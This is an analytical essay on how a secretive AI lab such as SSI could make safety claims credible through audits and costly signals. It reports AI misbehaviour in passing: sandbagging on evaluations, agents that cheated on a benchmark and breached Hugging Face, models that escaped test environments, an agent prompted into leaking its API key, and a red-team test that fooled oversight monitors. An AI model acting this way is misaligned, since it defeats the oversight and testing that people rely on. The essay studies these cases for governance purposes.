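# Credible Safety Assurance Without Disclosing Methods or Capabilities

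## The problem of believing a developer that publishes nothing

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given to someone who cannot check it themselves. Airline passengers and bank depositors rely on it because other people have inspected the engines and the books. In artificial intelligence, the claim is usually that a model, the trained program on which a chatbot or software agent runs, will not cause serious harm. Customers, governments and rival developers all want this assurance, and they ordinarily get some of it from the developer's openness. Other scientists scrutinize the research the developer publishes, and thousands of strangers try to make the model misbehave once the developer sells access to it.

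A developer that releases no models and publishes no methods gives outsiders neither kind of evidence. It may still claim that its work is safe, and the claim may well be true. The problem is how to give outsiders good reasons to believe it while the developer keeps its secrets.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

The best-known real case is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, announced it on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people across nearly all intellectual work. SSI's founding statement, posted on a website that Fortune (2024) called "bare-bones", named a safe version of it as the company's one goal and one product. The founders wrote that they planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always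 remains ahead", and that their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. The statement, which was still on the site in August 2025, gives no way to measure whether safety is ahead and does not mention outside checks.

In September 2024 SSI raised $1 billion. Gross said the company would spend "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing its product to market (Business Day, 2024). In an interview the same week, published as The Star's *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), Sutskever said that no AI company open-sourced its primary work and that SSI would not either, but that he hoped to release at least some of its safety research. By 2025 the commercial plan sounded stricter. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that SSI would release no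 product until it had built superintelligence. The same report said that SSI had about 20 staff, discouraged them from naming the company on LinkedIn, and required job candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

SSI has published very little since. In late December 2025, its news page, *Updates* (2025), listed only the September 2024 funding round and a July 2025 notice that Gross had left and Sutskever was now chief executive. According to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an August 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the company had made no research results public in two years. If that is right, the safety research that Sutskever hoped to share in 2024 had not appeared.

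The fullest public account of SSI's thinking is an interview that Sutskever gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything on the way. "Maybe," Sutskever answered. He said that timelines might be long, and that he now put more weight on letting people see powerful AI early because a working system convinces people in a way that essays about AI do not. Even under the original plan, he said, the release would be gradual. He would not discuss his ideas about how a machine might learn as efficiently as a person. He said that SSI had enough computing power to convince "ourselves and anyone else" that its approach is correct, but he did not say how anyone else would see the evidence. He also predicted that fierce competitors would begin to collaborate on safety as AI grew more powerful, but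 this prediction does not commit SSI to anything.

In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in SSI, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI* (2026). A month later one of SSI's investors said that the company's first model was days away, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, which also called the company's operations a mystery. No release appears to have followed by early October. Some larger developers promised in 2026 to admit outside assessors, but there is no such promise in SSI's founding statement, its news page as of December 2025, or its joint announcement with Nvidia.

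SSI is an extreme case but not the only one. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 new independent AI laboratories that were founded over two years and raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial offering, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

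A model can hurt people in several ways even if nobody can buy it.

Theft is the simplest risk. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Keeping a model off the market does not prevent theft, and a secret model may well be a more attractive target than a public one.

The problem also applies to internal use, a developer's use of its own models in research and operations, whether or not it releases them. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel described a case in which a learning algorithm becomes as good as its makers at machine-learning research and so begins to improve itself. This could happen inside one company without any customers, and outsiders would learn of it when the company chose to tell them.

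A developer can also lose control of a model during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that two models OpenAI was testing were involved in a security breach in the summer of 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that OpenAI paused some of its development for two weeks. The evaluation harmed another company, and an unreleased model at SSI or any other developer could fail in the same way.

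Private testers cannot test such a model because the developer has not given them access. Governments are in a better position, but so far their chance to test a model has often come from its planned release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, so that officials could assess its capabilities before the public launch on 9 July. The officials could seek a delay because a launch was planned. When a developer has no launch date, they have no such opportunity unless a law or an agreement creates one.

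### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have respectable reasons to stay quiet, and competition is the most obvious. Sutskever told Patel that when a company brings out a really new kind of system, rivals will not see how it works, but they will see that something different is possible, "and that is information". For a company whose main asset is an idea, even a demonstration reveals something to rivals, and test scores can too. In autumn 2026 OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI noted in *People must remain in control of the future* that it did so even though the figures were competitively sensitive.

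Preventing misuse is another reason for secrecy. If a model can write a working attack on a hospital's network, a complete test report, with the prompts and outputs, is partly a set of instructions for the attack. Developers also have security reasons to withhold information, since knowing who works on the model and how it is guarded would help a thief. This makes SSI's rules about phones and LinkedIn seem less strange.

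SSI's way of thinking gives it a further reason not to publish. Its founders wrote that they treat safety and capability in tandem, and Sutskever suggested to Patel that much of the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the values people intend) comes from unreliable generalization. He thinks the same weakness keeps current models from learning as people do. If he is right, a paper that explained how SSI makes its models safe would also explain how it makes them powerful. This position is coherent, but it is also very convenient, since it would excuse a developer from publishing any safety work at all.

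A developer may also have self-serving reasons for secrecy. Secrecy can hide careless practice from regulators and from people who might sue, and it can hide an absence of results. A company with no product has no sales figures that could disappoint investors, and sceptics have suspected that SSI is silent because it has no ideas that its rivals lack. When Gross left for Meta in 2025, Patel told Sutskever that people doubted a founder would leave if the company had made many breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta had tried to buy SSI, that he had refused, and that Gross had taken the chance of near-term money and was the only one to leave. Both accounts fit the known facts, so outsiders have to judge SSI from weak evidence such as departures and valuations.

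The respectable reasons for secrecy justify hiding a method, a dangerous test result or the layout of a security system, but they hardly justify hiding whether any outsider has examined the work or what question the outsider asked.

A developer's silence also harms its rivals. OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and that its pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 hurt its competitive position. A developer that suspects its competitors of cutting corners on safety has less reason to be careful. Credible assurance from a secretive laboratory would therefore help its competitors, even if they learned none of its methods.

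### Where the trust goes

Every scheme that lets a developer keep its secrets and still be believed relies on a verifier, which might be an auditing firm, a government laboratory or a piece of hardware. The developer shows its evidence to the verifier. A human verifier will normally sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what it may reveal about that evidence. The verifier then gives the public its conclusion as an attestation, a signed statement by an accountable party or a device that something is the case.

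When a developer publishes its evidence, readers don't have to trust any particular critic, because another critic can redo the work. When the evidence is confidential, the public has to believe that the verifier was competent, saw the right things, and was free to report a failure. Much of the public's trust therefore shifts from the developer to the verifier, but the public still has to place some trust in the developer, because the verifier depends on it for access.

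A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Let *p* be the probability that a reader gives the safety claim before hearing from the verifier. Let *t* be the chance that the verifier passes a true claim, and *f* the chance that it passes a false one. By Bayes' rule, the reader's probability after a pass should be

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Take a reader who starts at 50 per cent and a verifier who passes 95 per cent of true claims. If the verifier passes only 5 per cent of false claims, a pass lifts the reader to 95 per cent. If it passes half of them, the reader gets to about 66 per cent. If it passes false claims as often as true ones, the reader stays at 50. The certificate looks the same in all three cases. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is not.)

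So the public needs to know *f*, but secrecy makes it hard to estimate. A verifier may pass a false claim because its tests were weak, because the developer gave it the wrong model, or because it wanted to keep the client. Readers can look for signs of each in a full report, but with a one-line attestation they must rely on the verifier's track record, its independence and the terms on which it worked.

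SSI's dealings with Nvidia resemble such a chain. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had entered the partnership after obtaining "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. That an outsider invested a reported $5 billion after seeing the research is some evidence that it is promising, but very weak evidence of safety. The announcement mentions no safety examination. Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use, and Globes thought it likely that the investment would come back to Nvidia through purchases of its processors. Such an investor might well have said yes whether or not SSI's safety claims were true, which in the terms above would put *f* close to *t*.

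### Three claims to test

SSI's own promise makes poor material for a verifier. Safety and capability have no common unit, so it is unclear what observation would show that safety had fallen behind. It is more useful to imagine a secret laboratory that makes sharper claims. This laboratory trains powerful models, uses them internally, releases none of them and publishes no methods, but it would like the public to believe the following:

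- **Claim A:** its best model lacks a named dangerous capability, for example the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help.
- **Claim B:** its internal controls work. Nobody can copy the model out of the building unnoticed, say, and the laboratory's software agents cannot act outside the machines it has assigned to them.
- **Claim C:** it will stop if a named danger appears, for example by halting training if a later model acquires the capability in claim A.

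Claim A concerns one model at one date, and a verifier with access can test it. Testing can reveal failures, as Singh notes, but it cannot prove that every significant problem is gone. The verifier also has to know that the model being tested is the laboratory's best. The result can also become outdated. Sutskever described to Patel a superintelligence that would start out like an eager student and learn its jobs after deployment. If the secret laboratory's models keep learning in that way, a test provides only indirect evidence about the model as it exists a few days later.

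Claim B is about how an organisation behaves day to day, including when no inspector is there. A single visit may find everything in order because the laboratory knew the inspector was coming. The verifier also wants to establish that some things did not happen, which is difficult because, for example, a theft that nobody noticed leaves no entry in the incident log.

Claim C is about a decision the laboratory has not yet made, so neither tests of today's model nor the laboratory's sincerity can settle it. SSI planned to sell nothing before superintelligence, but by November 2025 that plan had become a "maybe", and Sutskever gave sensible reasons for the change. A laboratory that had sincerely promised to stop could also find sensible reasons to continue. A verifier of claim C therefore has to ask what would hold the laboratory to its promise if it changed its mind.

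## Auditing models, processes and governance

The secret laboratory's three claims each require a different kind of audit. For claim A, that the best model lacks a dangerous capability, the auditor conducts a model audit by testing the model and observing how it behaves. Claim B is about controls, so the auditor conducts a process audit to check whether those controls exist and operate from day to day. Claim C, the promise to stop, depends mostly on people. In a governance audit, the auditor examines who makes the important decisions, what information they use, and who can say no.

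*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for combining such checks. It calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety claims with deep access to non-public information. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy at OpenAI who now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already test models for developers, so the paper draws on experience but was partly written by people who would do the auditing. It warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor may find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but never see a riskier research model that staff use internally, and a laboratory that releases nothing has only internal models.

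### Testing the model

A model audit uses the model's behaviour as evidence. Evaluators give the model questions, scenarios or whole tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and record what it does. Some evaluators look for capabilities and others for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

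Such tests can show that a capability is present much more easily than that it is absent. If the model breaks into the practice network even once, that is strong evidence that it has the skill, provided the evaluators have ruled out that it had seen the solution in training or exploited a flaw in the test. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have phrased the task badly, given the model poor tools or stopped too soon. The model may even have done badly on purpose to stay under a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging.

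Repeating the test gives only limited assurance. If the model would succeed in a fraction *q* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 per cent and 300 attempts, that chance is about 5 per cent, so after 300 straight failures an evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But the rate could still be half a per cent, and an attacker who could try a thousand times at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. More importantly, the 300 failures are evidence only about attempts made in the same way. The evaluator has not measured *q* for attempts with a better prompt, a set of hacking tools or more computing time.

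Claim A therefore depends on elicitation, which means trying to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. Evaluators can switch off the safety filters, test a version that complies with every request, or train the model further on the task. Brundage and colleagues think that to put an upper bound on the risk, auditors need versions without guardrails.

Elicitation is likely to be hardest at a laboratory that has found a new way for machines to learn, as SSI hopes to, and this is the kind of laboratory where it matters. Evaluators know how to get good work out of ordinary language models partly because many people use them and share their tricks. Only the new laboratory's own staff would know how to get the most out of its model. The staff could help the evaluators, but they have little reason to try hard to refute their own claim.

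An honest evaluator will therefore word a clean result narrowly. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a basic audit, in which the auditors worked for three weeks through an API (a connection for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs) and found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Claim A is broader. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test.

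Results from a model audit also become outdated quickly. The weights that the evaluators tested may stay the same for years, but the model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. A developer can make the model more dangerous without further training by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter, and Brundage and colleagues think that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. The audit also does not show whether the developer has a better model that it did not hand over.

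### Checking the process

In a process audit, the auditor reads the laboratory's policies and then checks records for evidence that staff followed them, such as access logs, change approvals, incident reports and the dates when staff ran required tests. Accountants have long audited computer security this way. Their standard product is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which follows the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

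These reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively throughout a period, and describes the tests and their results, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). To test the controls, auditors observe them on a sample of days from the period, as KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains. For example, QuesTek's Type 2 report (2025) covers the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024.

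METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting on their own, has a Type 1 report on itself. It has good reason to want a security report, because developers trust it with secrets that can include the existence of an unreleased model. For METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), the audit firm Insight Assurance examined the platform on which METR runs its evaluations. METR's controls include a quarterly review of who has access and a rule that a departing employee loses access within three days. The firm concluded that the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 to meet METR's security commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". It therefore judged quarterly reviews a sensible way to catch access that should have been removed, but gave no opinion on whether METR's staff did the reviews.

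The examination excluded developer sandboxes, where engineers try things out, and the services Amazon provides as METR's host. Insight Assurance signed its opinion on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date it described. By then, METR had changed its main internal evaluation service.

Two incidents in the following months show what such a report does not cover. In March 2026, as METR (2026) later disclosed, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server when a flaw in the app switched off its login check. An attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key, then used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits. In May, METR accidentally exposed a database tool that could have given outsiders access to unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the exposure, and METR believes that no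 attacker got sensitive information in either case. Neither incident contradicts Insight Assurance's opinion, which covered only the design of one platform on one day the previous August. A Type 2 report with the same scope might well have missed the March problem too, because the server was not part of the platform.

METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). An auditor who wants to know how controls work in practice would probably learn more from such a log than from the policy manual.

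A SOC 2 report would be a start for claim B. Some leading AI developers already use conventional security auditors, but Brundage and colleagues find that outside checks on problems specific to AI, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), are far less developed. An auditor could confirm that a laboratory encrypts its laptops without checking whether its software agents can leave the machines assigned to them.

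Even if the secret laboratory tests every new model before anyone uses it, sends the score to a committee and always stops when the score passes a set threshold, it can still end up with a dangerous model. The tests may have failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, the threshold may have been too high, or nobody may have thought to test for the danger. A process auditor would still find the paperwork in order. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for a more thorough audit confirms that a developer followed its release gate, but the gate may still be in the wrong place.

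The incidents of summer 2026 come close to this. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and Anthropic's models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These are not pure cases, since a good audit of the test environments might have caught the leaks. But both companies were running cybersecurity tests, as a careful developer should, and an auditor who checked only whether such tests were run would have passed them.

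### Finding out who decides

A governance audit relies on evidence about people. Auditors read organisation charts, minutes, release checklists and records of how staff escalated concerns, and they interview employees from different departments to compare the written policy with what happens. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor needs to know who produced the documents and what incentives they had, because this indicates how far to trust everything else.

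An audit can easily confirm that governance structures exist without establishing whether they work. The controls in METR's SOC 2 report include a yearly cybersecurity briefing for the board and independent directors. An auditor can verify both without learning whether the board has ever refused anything. For claim C, an auditor would learn more by asking who at the laboratory could halt a training run immediately, whether that person would see the test results in time, and what happened to the last person who tried to halt one.

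Interviews only help if employees feel free to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, an auditor interviewing OpenAI's staff that month would have had to wonder what they were leaving out. The problem could be worse at a company with 20 employees, where management could easily guess who had said what.

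Governance changes more slowly than software, and Brundage and colleagues suggest deep assessments once or twice a year. That seems reasonable for a large company, but in a small one a single departure can change who can say no, as may have happened at SSI when one of its three founders left and another became chief executive. A governance audit also doesn't show whether a model is safe, because a conscientious committee can approve a dangerous model if the tests it relies on are poor. Nor can it establish that the people it identifies as responsible for deciding to stop will do so. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any leading AI company's safety culture, so there is hardly any experience to draw on.

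### Four levels of assurance

Audits of the same object can differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Deception it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | None. Auditors take the company's statements largely at face value |
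| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and of decisions; interviews across departments | Cherry-picked results, but not sustained concealment or hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; detailed accounts of computing use | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs, but not sabotaged monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties |
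| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent audit teams; tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits | Determined cheating by a well-resourced developer, including fairly small hidden training runs |

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes the first level, AAL-1, as similar to the outside evaluations that laboratories use now. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

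In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practicable in the first half of that year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. The dates look optimistic, since the paper also describes AAL-4 as infeasible today, and Brundage admits in *The Launch of AVERI* that the paper offers only a vision and that real auditing standards would need much more detail.

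They also estimate, very roughly, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. A company that has just taken a reported $5 billion investment can afford any of these, although answering an auditor's questions for months would strain a staff of 20.

A sceptic's main worry about a secretive developer is that it may be hiding something. The table shows that auditors can only begin to rule out serious concealment at AAL-3, which nobody yet offers. Brundage and colleagues say that when the stakes are very high, a very sceptical party who expects the company to exploit any opportunity to cheat would not rely on even an AAL-3 result.

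### Audits without a release date

A laboratory that plans no launch needs another occasion for an audit. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, and they list training runs, further training of an existing model and serious incidents as events that can each trigger a review. Such reviews have begun. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in autumn 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's two assessments will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Because that model is still in training, the same work could be done at a laboratory with nothing to sell. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models for a report on the harm that AI agents might do inside an AI company.

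AAL-1 fits the secret laboratory poorly. An auditor at that level looks at one system and says little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the audited system, and a small laboratory might claim this exception. But an outsider would have to take the laboratory's word for what else it is training, which is what is in doubt.

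AAL-2 is more promising, with some adjustment. Under it, auditors check, among other things, that the model they examine is the one the developer has deployed. The secret laboratory has no public product to compare, but the auditors could instead check the model that its researchers and software agents run every day. They could begin when a large training run begins and return after any serious incident. This would give fairly good evidence on claim A for the models they saw, but it could not rule out a better model that the laboratory kept from them.

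On paper, AAL-3 suits this laboratory best. Its auditors stay for years and review training decisions as they happen, so it does not matter that there is no release date. They also look for undisclosed training runs by tracking how the laboratory uses its processors. This tracking, called compute accounting, is the most direct way to check that "our best model" really is the best. If the laboratory's models keep learning while they work, there may be no separate training run to trigger a review, and continuous monitoring of this kind would be the only sensible option.

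Determining who falls under the scheme is also difficult. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by performance on general capability benchmarks, relative to the best systems of the past year. An outsider cannot apply this test to a laboratory that publishes no scores. Thresholds based on computing power or spending are cruder, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, but an outsider could at least estimate either quantity.

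### Do process audits protect secrets better?

The secret laboratory might prefer to offer a process audit and give no one access to its models. An auditor can confirm that the laboratory reviews access to its weights every quarter without learning what the weights can do. Almost any technology company could publish a list of controls like METR's without helping a rival, whereas publishing a test score could help one.

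This argument is good for ordinary security controls but much weaker for the processes that matter most to safety. To judge whether a laboratory tested its model at the right points in training, an auditor has to know how the training works and what went wrong. METR sorts the confidential data it handles by sensitivity, and it puts training processes, release dates and internal incidents in the top category, above the outputs of unreleased models. An evaluator who only sends a model questions may learn how good it is without learning how it was built, so for a company whose main asset is a method, a model test could easily reveal less than a serious process audit.

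Nobody can say whether a process is adequate without knowing how capable the model is. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the monitors meant to catch it. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find such an escape very hard. The monitoring was therefore too weak for a skilled human whose notes stayed private, but probably strong enough for the models of the time. An auditor who checked only that the monitoring ran every night would have written the same report in either case.

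In practice, the auditor of claim B will need at least a rough upper bound on what the model can do, from its own tests or from tests it has checked. The auditor could skip this step if the laboratory's controls would hold even against an extremely capable model. A few simple measures meet that standard, such as cutting a computer off from every network. But a laboratory that wants its agents to do useful research has to give them tools and access, and nobody knows which controls would then hold against a system much more capable than today's. The laboratory need not publish the upper bound, but it must let the auditor establish it, which requires some access to the model.

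## Signaling safety that outsiders cannot observe

Until a secret laboratory chooses to let an auditor in, outsiders have to judge it by what they can see, such as whom it hires, what it sells, what it promises and what it keeps quiet about. Economists have studied for half a century when visible behaviour reveals a hidden quality. Their models, built for used cars and job applicants, also help to sort the evidence about a company like SSI.

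### Hidden quality and cheap talk

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, and at any given price only owners who value their cars at less than that price will sell. On average, the cars on offer are therefore worth at most half the price to their owners and at most three quarters of it to buyers. Since this is true at every price, buyers will not buy and no cars are sold.

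The same could happen with safety. If outsiders cannot tell careful laboratories from careless ones, they will trust both moderately. The careful laboratory pays for its slow testing and strong security alone, while the whole industry shares the gain in reputation. Akerlof's costs of dishonesty include the loss of honest business that dishonest sellers drive out. Here, the loss would be a careful laboratory that stops being careful.

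A laboratory that works in secret has ruled out the obvious remedy of publishing everything. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which applies Akerlof's model to a simulated market for AI systems, notes that full disclosure solves the problem by aligning users' choices with true quality.

A laboratory that does not disclose its methods or capabilities can still say that it is safe. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because making it takes no money or effort. Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives the example of a game in which one player sees a coin land and both win if the other learns the result. The players will soon settle on messages that work. But a careless laboratory does not want outsiders to learn that it is careless, and it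 can publish the same reassurance as easily as a careful one. Rosenstock concludes that stated ethical commitments cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. SSI's founding promise that safety will always remain ahead is a commitment of this kind.

### The separating condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines when an employer can learn about an applicant's productivity from their education. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, and education does not change what anyone is worth. Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone who reaches some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will stay below *y*\* if 2 − *y*\* < 1, so *y*\* has to be above 1. The more productive ones will reach it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so *y*\* has to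 be below 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants reach it, which confirms the employer's belief that those who do are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1.

The same reasoning applies to laboratories. Let *G* be what a laboratory gains when outsiders believe it is safe, *s* the cost of some signal to a safe laboratory, and *u* its cost to an unsafe one. The signal separates the two if

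*s* < *G* < *u*.

A signal separates safe laboratories from unsafe ones when an unsafe laboratory would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted, while a safe one would still come out ahead. If an expensive gesture costs both laboratories the same and they gain the same from it, either both will make it or neither will, and outsiders learn nothing. Spence also pointed out that education may be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may be correlated with one ability and not with another. Likewise, a signal that separates laboratories with good security (claim B) from those without may be useless for claim A, about what the model can do.

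The difficulty of imitating a signal can also change over time. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who signal through the quality of their work, and finds that AI tools can make imitation easier until strong and weak senders produce the same thing. In one range of quality, only the weaker sender uses the tool, because it saves more by doing so. A careless laboratory can now have its own model draft a long, well-written safety policy, which was never strong evidence of safety but used to take some effort.

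### Sunk costs and tied hands

Costly signals also differ in when the sender bears the cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds that a national leader can send. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilizing troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down, such as punishment by voters at home for a broken promise.

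*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, applied this distinction to AI, along with two other kinds of cost taken from existing scholarship on signaling.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the cost | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
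| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes: the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET's definition of a costly signal is a little loose. CSET describes it as a signal whose sender loses something by backing down, but a sunk cost is lost whether or not the sender backs down. Its examples also mix governments with companies. It lists a licensing rule under sunk costs, and adopting one may reveal something about a government, but obeying it reveals little about a laboratory, since careless rivals must obey it too. CSET does warn that companies may see costs differently from governments, and that transparency for the sake of signaling can conflict with security.

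The most careful later application concerns states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find sunk costs poorly suited to this because an aggressive state gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one does, since trust gives it time to become dominant. It will therefore bear any sunk cost that the restrained state would, and wait. Installment costs fail for the same reason. The argument also applies to a laboratory that expects superintelligence to make it richer than any company in history. In the terms above, *G* is larger for the unsafe laboratory, so having to spend a few hundred million dollars on looking careful will not deter it.

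Claim C, the promise to stop, therefore calls for tied hands or reducible costs, but Patell and Guest identify two problems with these signals. In the power shift problem, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to an actor that has since become much more powerful. In the type shift problem, a sender may be sincere now but want something else later, because the people in charge have changed or have changed their minds. SSI's reconsideration of its plan to sell nothing before superintelligence is a mild example of a type shift.

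### Four candidate signals

**Safety hires.** Careless and careful laboratories pay safety researchers about the same salary, and a careless one recovers part of it because someone who can make a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. So *u* is hardly above *s*. Hiring safety researchers is a stronger signal if they are free to resign and explain why, because a careless laboratory then has more to fear from employing them. Outsiders can learn little about SSI's hires, as it reportedly discourages its staff from naming the company on LinkedIn. Its best-known employee is Sutskever, whose past as OpenAI's chief scientist is closer to what Spence called an index, an observable trait that its owner cannot alter. But far too few people have had such a career for anyone to know how well it predicts a safe laboratory.

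A company can signal its commitment to safety by giving up sales, which can be a real sacrifice. One of CSET's case studies looks at how companies release language models, including Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, giving access to selected partners instead, and published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's capabilities and risks).

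It is debatable how much a developer sacrifices by withholding its best model. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* observes that competitors soon distill leading models after release, training cheaper models on their outputs. On that view, withholding a model also protects it from copying, and a careless developer might do the same for profit. The signal also works only if outsiders can tell what the developer has given up. Anthropic described its withheld model at great length, but if a developer describes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is forgoing billions or has nothing anyone would buy.

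A company can write a public purpose into its corporate charter. This is easy to do, so its value as a signal depends on tying the company's hands afterward, which requires that someone can notice a breach, prove it, and penalize the company for it. Vague wording makes a breach impossible to prove, as with SSI's promise to keep safety ahead. Even detailed documents leave room for argument. One critic argues in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* that Anthropic's corporate documents and conduct are evidence of a commercial and strategic mission, which is not how the company describes itself.

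Breaches can be hard to notice. AI developers' safety frameworks set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures how often developers change these frameworks without saying so, by comparing the changes with each company's own account of them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, also logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. If a developer can soften a promise without anyone noticing, it faces almost no penalty for breaking it. This kind of monitoring requires a published text, which the secret laboratory may not have.

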